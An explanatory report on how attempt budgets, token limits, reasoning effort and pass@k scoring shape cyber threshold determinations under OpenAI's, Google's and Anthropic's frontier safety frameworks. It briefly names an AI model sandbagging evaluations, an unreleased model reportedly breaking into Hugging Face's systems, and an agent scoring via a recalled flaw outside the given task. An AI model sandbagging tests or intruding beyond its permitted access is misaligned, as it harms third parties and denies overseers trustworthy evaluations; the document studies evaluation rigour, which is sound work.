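# Attempt budgets and cyber threshold determinations in frontier AI safety frameworks

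## What is a cyber threshold determination, and where does the attempt budget enter it?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. The developer names the capabilities of concern, describes for each a threshold at which the danger becomes serious, and commits to safeguards once a model reaches it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish one of these frameworks. A threshold determination is the developer's formal finding that a model has, has not or may have reached a threshold.

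A cyber threshold determination rests largely on tests of a model's hacking ability. Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it could break into a well-defended network, so the developer gives it hacking tasks, counts the successes and infers what it could do outside the laboratory. The tester limits the number of attempts, the number of actions or hours in each attempt, and the amount of reasoning before each action. Together these limits make up the attempt budget. A model that fails within the budget might have succeeded with a larger one, and the developer cannot tell from the score alone which failures a larger budget would have prevented.

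### From a test score to a formal finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. High is roughly the ability to automate attacks on reasonably defended targets. Critical, the higher threshold, includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Before OpenAI deploys a new frontier model, it runs a set of automated tests. It sets a score for each test in advance, called the indicative threshold, and treats a result above that score as a sign that the model may have reached the capability level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive evidence such as expert testing or an outside evaluation. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound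 the tests were, and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decide. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

Under this procedure, a high score prompts a closer look. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, however, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A test that stops a model too early can therefore produce a misleadingly low score that nobody is required to re-examine.

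Some clear examples of indicative thresholds come from biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model GPT-6 Astra, sets a threshold of 31% on a test of virology troubleshooting, because about four in five human experts score below that. Astra scored 55.78%. On a test about laboratory protocols, the threshold was 54% and Astra scored 41.36%. After OpenAI counted refusals as successes, Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative, but people at the company considered the scores and decided to treat Astra as High in biology anyway, as a precaution.

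The cyber determination for the same model took about four weeks to reach its final form. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The system card of 3 September contains the firm finding that Astra reaches Critical. As evidence, OpenAI cites automated benchmarks, along with expert-led trials in which Astra wrote working exploits against a browser and an operating-system kernel without human guidance.

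OpenAI began applying safeguards before that last step. Once it thought that Astra *might* be Critical, it encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every run in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not comply. For the public release, it added stronger training against misuse and live monitoring for unauthorised actions.

A "may have reached" finding can therefore have much the same practical effect as a "has reached" finding. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex with High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model met the High cyber threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it did. To declare a model *below* a threshold, a developer needs a rule-out, which is a finding that the model lacks a capability, inferred from failed attempts. Most of the difficulty with attempt budgets arises in rule-outs.

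### An agent at work, and what stops it

The most common kind of cyber test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, where an ordinary user could not reach it, and whoever recovers it has solved the task. OpenAI's professional-level CTF test for its model GPT-5.2-Codex consists of multi-step challenges in a Linux environment.

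A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, the tester wraps it in a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Suppose the flag is in a file on a small web server. The model lists the files it has received, reads the server's source code, identifies the login page as a possible weak point and writes a short script to probe it. The script crashes, so the model fixes the error and runs it again. The second run shows that the login page is sound, so the model returns to the code and picks another target. After dozens or hundreds of such steps, it either submits a string for the grader to compare with the real flag or reaches a limit.

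The tester chooses which limits apply to an attempt. A step limit caps the number of actions. A token budget caps how much text the model may process or write, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. A time limit caps the elapsed time. A model that reasons at length before each command can run out of tokens after a few steps, while one that issues many short commands can reach the step limit with most of its tokens unused. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing, OpenAI capped tokens but not time.

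The tester also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Some modes run several agents at once. In the expert-led trials of Astra, OpenAI used a setting called Ultra, in which a single "attempt" could include the work of up to 64 subordinate agents.

A long hacking attempt may fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can keep in view. Without compaction, the window limits the attempt regardless of the tester's stated token budget. With compaction, the system summarises the earlier work and the agent continues from the summary. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model it judged below High in cyber, as trained to work this way over millions of tokens in a single task. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for that model, that each summary can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed.

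Finally, the tester decides how many attempts to allow. *More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two ways to use the same amount of computation. One long attempt gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short attempts raise the chance that at least one starts well. The two are poor substitutes for each other when a task has many dependent steps, since four attempts that each stop halfway do not complete the task.

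*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) reports results on its benchmark, SRE-Bench, under two very different sets of conditions. SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering, the work of figuring out what a program does from its compiled form (a binary) without the source code. It contains 262 binaries built from 19 programs that experts wrote for the benchmark, so that the programs could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each binary has six tasks, and an agent must complete all six to solve the binary.

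| | Public-facing test | Internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent for every model | the developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) |
| Attempts per binary | 1 | 4 in most settings |
| Step limit | 500 | none |
| Time limit | 6 hours | none |
| Reasoning effort | highest available | several levels, up to Max |
| Cyber safeguards | on, where available | off |
| Binaries solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% of graded runs | 55.8% per attempt at Max effort |

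GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest cyber model before Astra. The gap between its two scores can't be attributed to the budget alone, because the harness and safeguards also changed. The gap still shows that a score is hard to interpret without its test conditions. For example, the results table in OpenAI's launch announcement lists 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench and 12.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the same row, although the Sol score comes from the uncapped test and the Opus score matches that model's result in the capped one.

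In the internal test, Spence and colleagues could isolate the effect of reasoning effort for the OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of binaries per attempt at Medium effort and 55.8% at Max. Extra attempts did not make up for low effort. With four attempts at Medium, which used about 116,000 output tokens in total, the model solved 8.8% of the binaries at least once. With one attempt at XHigh, which used about 143,000 tokens, it solved 41.2%.

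### Turning attempts into a score

A tester who gives a model several attempts at each task must combine the results into one number. Averaging them gives pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. Counting a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded gives pass@k. The most generous method is to pool partial results across attempts. ExploitBench, a benchmark built on flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, has 16 markers of progress for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. OpenAI gives a model five attempts and credits every marker that appears in any of them. An attempt that runs arbitrary code earns all 16.

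An invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are five attempts at a task with 16 markers. One attempt reaches markers 1 to 5, another reaches markers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the other three reach only markers 1 to 3. The average score is 3.6 markers, or 22.5%. The best single attempt scores five markers, or 31%. The pooled score counts every marker that at least one attempt reached, so it is six markers, or 37.5%, though no single attempt reached more than five.

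Pass@k needs some care in the calculation. A tester who runs exactly *k* attempts and records whether one succeeded gets a noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, run a larger number *n* of attempts at each task, count the *c* that succeed, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random handful of *k* attempts contains no success. Take ten attempts of which three succeed, and let *k* be 4. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts from ten and 35 ways to pick four from the seven failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed rate of 30% and compute 1 − 0.7⁴, which gives 76%. Chen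 and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

SRE-Bench results show how much the choice between pass@1 and pass@4 can matter. OpenAI reports pass@4 results of 99.2% for Astra and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the text of the Astra system card, and pass@1 results of 88.0% and 55.9% in the launch announcement. Spence and colleagues report a pass@1 result of 55.8% for Sol, a difference that one of the 1,048 attempts would explain.

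Four attempts thus raised Sol's success rate from about 56% to 69%, a surprisingly small gain. If every binary had had the same 55.9% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of four straight failures would have been 0.441⁴, or just under 4%, and pass@4 would have been about 96%. Around ten binaries would have remained unsolved, rather than the actual 82.

This is because the binaries differ in difficulty. Averaging the breakdown by program type in Spence and colleagues' appendix over programming languages shows these differences. The last column below gives what pass@4 would be if all binaries in a row were equally hard.

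| Program type | Binaries | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | 64 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| File format | 64 | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Firmware | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 99.9% |
| Malware | 64 | 20.3% | 48.4% | 59.7% |
| Game | 64 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 41.4% |
| All | 262 | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

Sol nearly always succeeded on protocols and file formats, so repeated attempts only made up for occasional failures. Repeats helped most on malware, where they more than doubled the share of binaries solved. They made no difference on firmware, where Sol solved five of the six binaries in all four attempts and the sixth in none. They also added little on games written in Rust, where Sol succeeded in only one of 64 attempts. Across the whole benchmark, Sol succeeded in about 81% of its attempts on binaries that it solved at least once.

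An average success rate is therefore not enough to predict pass@10 or pass@100. Both depend on how many tasks have a small but real chance of success and how many have practically none, and these two kinds of task are hard to tell apart with only a few attempts at each.

A pass@k score may overstate what an attacker could achieve if the attacker can't identify the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that it scores the best of *k* attempts as picked by an oracle, someone who already knows which one is right. In their experiments with an early code-writing model, 77.5% of problems had a correct solution among 100 samples. When the researchers chose one sample per problem using the model's own confidence, only 44.5% of problems were solved. Spence and colleagues raise the same caution about SRE-Bench, where a private grader picks out the correct submission. Astra at Max effort produced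 both correct and incorrect submissions for 69 binaries, and the experiment did not test whether it could have chosen between them.

How much this matters varies with the task. In much of hacking, an attacker needs no oracle because it is immediately clear whether an attempt worked. For a CTF or a working exploit, pass@k is therefore a fair picture of what a patient attacker could get. It overstates the attacker's chances when the product is an analysis whose errors surface only later, or when a failed attempt alerts the defender.

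### Why a success weighs more than a failure

One valid success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, no matter how often it fails elsewhere. Testers need to check that the success is valid, because an agent may reach the flag through a fault in the test or from memory. OpenAI found that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but earned full marks by using a different published flaw that it recalled in the same software.

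A failure supports a much narrower conclusion, that the capability did not appear with this budget and harness. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is about 53% after four failed attempts (the number in SRE-Bench), 26% after ten, and 10% after thirty.

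These numbers are weak evidence for a rule-out. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail all of ten attempts about 35% of the time, and an attacker who lets it try thirty times has a 96% chance of at least one success. Testers can reduce the uncertainty somewhat by pooling results from similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts on each of fifteen of the sixteen Rust game binaries. Four failures on one binary leave a lot of uncertainty, but if the fifteen are alike, pooling their sixty failures lowers the upper bound on the success rate to about 5%.

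The calculation bounds the success rate only at the tested budget. If a task takes 300 steps and every attempt ends at step 100, a thousand failures show beyond reasonable doubt that the model cannot do the task in 100 steps, but they don't show whether it can do it in 300. AISI saw this with one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. No model completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. More attempts at a smaller budget would have produced more failures and a tighter but misleading bound.

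OpenAI accepts the general point. In the Astra card, it calls its evaluations a lower bound on the model's capabilities and says that longer attempts, among other things, could bring out more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound. It argues that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer to its results, a cautious estimate of what better elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full capability) would have added. This seems right as far as it goes, but the size of the buffer is hard to estimate. A tester who ran GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench with only four attempts at Medium effort would have needed a buffer of sixty percentage points to cover the same model's result with four attempts at Max.

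## What do the safety frameworks require of cyber testing?

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's states how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task, or how many tokens it may use per attempt. OpenAI comes closest to fixing part of this budget by committing to test with its system's most capable settings, which presumably covers reasoning effort. The evaluator must infer the rest from the wording of the thresholds and a few sentences on elicitation.

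### OpenAI's wording

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. OpenAI gives two examples of how a model could do this. It could automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or it could automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

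There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical. A model with tools reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, whatever their severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

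Several of these words need a number before anyone can test them. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems are "many", or how many the tester should try. The word "can" is even harder to test, because a model that writes a working exploit once in a thousand attempts can write one in the ordinary sense, but a tester who stops at ten attempts will almost certainly not see it do so.

Suppose a tester picks 20 hardened systems, and the model has a 2% chance of producing a working exploit in each independent attempt at each system. With one attempt per system, the tester will most likely see no exploits. With ten attempts per system, the expected number of systems broken is between three and four, and with a hundred it is about 17. Seventeen of the 20 would surely count as "many" under OpenAI's definition and zero would not, so testers who allowed different numbers of attempts could reach opposite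 conclusions about the same model and both say they had applied the definition.

It is also unclear which systems count as "critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the company's September finding in looser terms, as the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" when given the right tools and access. This may only be a paraphrase for a general audience. But the expert-led trials of Astra targeted a browser and an operating-system kernel, which are well protected but may not be critical. That depends on whether the term covers widely used software or only things like power grids and hospitals.

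The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't limit what an attack may cost. Such a limit would imply a limit on attempts. The framework mentions cost only in its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. One criterion is that people could not already cause the harm at that scale, or for that cost, without frontier AI.

The wording suggests that cost should count differently at the two levels. High is about scaling. If every successful attack cost $50,000 in computation, the model would not obviously have removed a bottleneck for ordinary criminals. The harm OpenAI describes for Critical is a catastrophe caused by someone acting alone, for example by hacking military or industrial systems, and one expensive success could be enough to cause it. Testing for Critical therefore probably requires a larger budget than testing for High, although OpenAI does not draw this conclusion.

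Knowing who the attacker is would also help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about help to "novice" actors with a basic technical background, but its cyber thresholds name no attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties, is slightly more specific. Tiers 2 and 3 of its three cyber tiers repeat most of the wording of High and Critical, but Tier 2 adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".

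An evaluator could at least estimate what a small organisation can spend on computation. However, OpenAI also lists consistency as a mark of a Tier 2 model, which suggests measuring the average success of a single attempt (pass@1) rather than one success in many. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds" but describes them without a score, success rate or cost. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written about version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber".

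### Google, Anthropic and the other developers

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models and is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Google calls its framework thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and the one for cyber is "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this additional harm against a world without generative AI.

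Google's threshold depends on expected harm in the world, which a benchmark score doesn't measure directly. To apply it, Google would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much more often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. In principle, expected harm handles attempt budgets fairly well. Fewer people will pay for an attack that takes a thousand attempts, so it should count for less than one that works the first time, but it should still count. Google publishes no figures for such a calculation, and without them "sufficient uplift" could mean almost anything.

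Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for a model's stealth and situational awareness. It has set none for cyber, though it may add more levels, so the only cyber marker below the CCL is the alert threshold. Google sets that threshold so that it gets a warning before a model reaches the CCL in the time between two full assessments.

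When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model's capabilities are "distant from a CCL" and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. An update is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also means that a high score can lead to a higher threshold instead of new safeguards. The judgement that the model is still distant from the CCL may rest on further tests with their own attempt budgets.

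Anthropic's policy has changed most. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the original policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and none is specifically about cyber.

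Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, took effect in May 2025. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. A weak result on a hacking test therefore could not put a model below a cyber threshold, whereas at OpenAI it could.

METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) described outcomes to prevent, including an automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) set its cyber threshold at a model that helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. This gives an evaluator more detail than OpenAI's wording, but it doesn't specify how long the attacker keeps trying. xAI's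 *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relied heavily on refusals and set a target of answering fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. That target tests the safeguards and gives little information about hacking ability.

### How hard the tester must try

OpenAI makes the strongest statement on elicitation. It wants its evaluations to come close to everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. It lists three ways to do this: using the highest-capability system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It aims to match the high end of what misusers would do, adjusted for the access they will have. For instance, if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning it, since attackers could.

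Read strictly, this standard is demanding. An adversary trying to break into a bank will not stop after four attempts if a fifth is easy to make, so a test with four attempts does not approximate what that adversary could extract from the model. But the standard depends on a threat model that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves, and the published cyber thresholds do not include the adversary's budget, so outsiders can't check whether a test met the standard. The list of means also omits the number and length of attempts, which testers are most likely to cut when time is short.

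Google explicitly includes test-time compute, which it calls "inference compute". It seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. "Appropriate" is weaker than OpenAI's "best" and "highest", and "seek to" weakens the commitment further. But a tester who followed Google's clause would be unlikely to overlook the compute budget.

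Google argues for caution most plainly in a note about a different threshold, the one for AI research. It says evaluations must be conservative because outside actors may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing it. Google exempts AI research from this concern because it does not expect outsiders to work harder on that than it does. The exemption does not extend to hacking, where a criminal group or an intelligence service could easily devote more resources to one target than a safety team devotes to a whole benchmark.

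Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar clause. To establish that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic's researchers had to show that they could not elicit useful results, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. They also had to consider the gains from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Extrapolation is sensible because testers can use smaller budgets than attackers if their results show how performance changes with budget. But this requires tests at several budgets, since a single score can't show a trend.

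| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Google, Frontier Safety Framework version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to match | high end of what misusers are expected to do | systems likely to be built with the model |
| Scaffolding | best available | "appropriate" |
| Reasoning and test-time compute | highest-capability settings | "appropriate" inference compute |
| Number of attempts | no figure | no figure |
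| Token budget or step limit | no figure | no figure |
| Who signs off | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | an unnamed "governance function" approves the remaining risk |

Leaving a fixed attempt budget out of a framework makes sense for two reasons. A limit of 500 steps might have been generous in 2024 but would stop many current agents partway through a task. A fixed number could also become a target, with companies testing up to it and no further. A framework could avoid both problems with a rule based on how scores change as the budget grows. For example, it could require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, or to report that it was still improving when they stopped. Neither OpenAI nor Google has adopted such a rule.

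Both companies instead allow for what their tests might miss. OpenAI says in the framework that it takes into account that its results are only a lower bound, but it gives no method for doing so. It mentions an upper bound only in the entry on sandbagging, which means a model deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. If the testers cannot overcome the sandbagging, OpenAI may use "a conservative upper bound" for the model's score without sandbagging. A model that runs out of tokens also scores below its ability, though not deliberately, and the framework has no similar provision for that case. Google refers to a safety buffer and says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

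In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins", such as by treating a model as over a threshold when in doubt, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This helps only if the testers recognise the doubt. A model that fails every task because each attempt ended too early may seem clearly below the threshold.

OpenAI also writes there that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, although passing them does not establish that the model has it. Success is still stronger evidence than failure about the *task* itself, because a valid success proves that the model can do it. But if the task is much easier than the threshold, success proves little about the threshold, while failure is informative, because a model that cannot solve a student exercise is unlikely to break into a hardened network. Failure supports this inference only if a capable model would have succeeded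 within the budget.

### Who decides that the testing is enough

At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The group may seek independent experts' opinions on the evidence, but for models that need deeper testing, OpenAI commits to outside evaluations only "when available and feasible". OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high recall", meaning that they miss few models that have reached a threshold. An attempt budget that is too small lowers recall, but nobody outside the company has a right under the framework to demand a larger one.

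Google does not say which body makes the decision. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached neither a CCL nor a Tracked Capability Level, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and release. For later versions of a model, it may use "light-weight versions" of its tests to confirm that they remain below the thresholds. Smaller tests make sense for a minor update, but they are riskier when the update makes the model better at long tasks, since a short test would be the least likely to detect the improvement.

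A larger budget could itself trigger a new assessment under OpenAI's framework. The framework applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including major new features, if they mean the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applies. A mode that runs dozens of agents at once or lets an agent work for days could well qualify. So could an agentic system used only inside the company, if it substantially advances what models can do. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

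OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category, and its reasoning for a decision to deploy. It may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI could meet the commitment on "scope of testing" by listing benchmarks, without disclosing attempts or token budgets. What the developers have published varies from test to test, as the later sections on each company show.

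### The rewriting of the Preparedness Framework

When OpenAI published version 2, it said that it had no model at Critical and expected to update the framework before any model got there. It therefore wrote only, under safeguards for that level, that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

Astra seems to have come before the update. In its first announcement of the model's cyber capability, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI still applied the version 2 definition of Critical almost word for word. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.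 Axios noted that most of the existing framework dates to 2023.

The August announcement does not cover elicitation. OpenAI wanted the new framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. These measures are for models that OpenAI already believes to be dangerous, and they do not specify how thoroughly the company should test a model before concluding that it is not dangerous.

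OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. It is unclear whether this is the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a companion to it. The posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, is organised around sandboxing, monitoring, safeguards and incident response, and no new version is mentioned in its headings.

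OpenAI thus made its finding on Astra under thresholds and an elicitation clause from April 2025. The clause is less dated than the rest of the document because "best presently-available scaffolds" covers compaction and teams of agents as they appear. OpenAI wrote it before it released models that could work over millions of tokens.

### What the law adds

GovAI describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. The code is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act.

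The Code has the most specific provisions on elicitation. In its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic misusers could achieve. The chapter lists test-time compute, scaffolding and tools among the things to adapt so that tests do not understate the model's capabilities. Signatories also commit to giving evaluation teams enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. This covers most of the attempt budget in principle, but the Code sets no figures.

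Signatories must report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities, but the public may receive only a summary. The AI Office could therefore know how many attempts a rule-out was based on even if readers of the system card do not.

California's law, in force since January 2026, is mostly about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and must follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law sets no standard for elicitation and does not require developers to list attempts or token budgets. But it does give legal weight to the commitments a company chooses to make, including what OpenAI says about lower bounds and safety margins in the Frontier Governance Framework.

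New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, the act does not prescribe an attempt budget.

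## How much does a larger budget raise measured cyber capability?

A larger attempt budget makes little difference if a hacking agent stops making progress early in the attempt, as many did until late 2025. Those agents lost track of what they had tried and recovered badly from failed commands, so doubling the budget usually did little to improve their results. In experiments published in 2026, recent models still solved new tasks tens of millions of tokens into an attempt, though the gain from a larger budget depends heavily on the task and the model.

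### Older and newer models at large budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests the security capabilities of AI models, each tested models on a subset of its private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than testers usually allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction. Some of the models were released in November 2025 and the rest earlier.

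Both groups of models did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. The models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's full capture-the-flag suite had 71 tasks when its researchers reanalysed the data a few months later, so 8% would be about six tasks. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

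Testers can calculate scores for several budgets from one experiment. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let every attempt run to the largest limit and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at a smaller budget *t* is the share of attempts that had succeeded by *t*. For example, if three of five attempts succeed, at 1 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens, and the other two fail, the score is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

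With this method, the curve can never fall, because an early success still counts at every larger budget. The method also assumes that an agent with a small budget would have worked the same way as one with a large budget. An agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might have been more economical, in which case the method understates the low-budget score and overstates the gain from a larger budget.

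On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. The gain from 25 million to 50 million tokens was therefore about as large as the gain from 1 million to 2 million, but it took 25 times as many extra tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, checked whether the curves had flattened by the end of the token budget. They had data on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each of the 71 tasks. They counted a curve as still rising if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models met this threshold, but it is very low. Each model made 355 attempts, so two successes in the second half of the token budget were enough to meet it. The result shows that none of the curves was completely flat, though a model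 could meet the threshold with little left to gain.

The differences between models are better evidence. McFadyen and colleagues found that ranking the ten models by release date gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score, or by how steeply they improved once they began to succeed. They estimated that the newest model's chance of solving a task of average difficulty in at least two of five attempts was 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. Newer models therefore finish the easy tasks sooner and have more of the budget left for the hard ones, where older models tended to get stuck.

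### Attacks with many linked steps

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. To test longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two of these ranges. The first, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network in which the agent must steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. The second is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

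At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. The operator needed no particular skill for this and only had to let the agent continue.

The 59% appears to be a relative gain, not a gain in percentage points. A 59% increase on 9.8 steps gives 15.6, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the average for Opus 4.6 at 16 steps. On that reading, ten times the budget added about six steps, compared with about eight from eighteen months of progress in the models.

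Step counts overstate how close the models came to finishing. The best attempt in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

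Two months after the newest model in that study came out, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, became the first to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. All these completions needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, but that minimum is uncertain because AISI had reported only twelve completions by May.

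With ten attempts per model, the success rates are also imprecise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. Because these ranges overlap, the later version of Mythos Preview may have been no better than the first at completing this range of simulated networks. Some models had only five attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which uses a different set of simulated networks, also reports high variance between runs.

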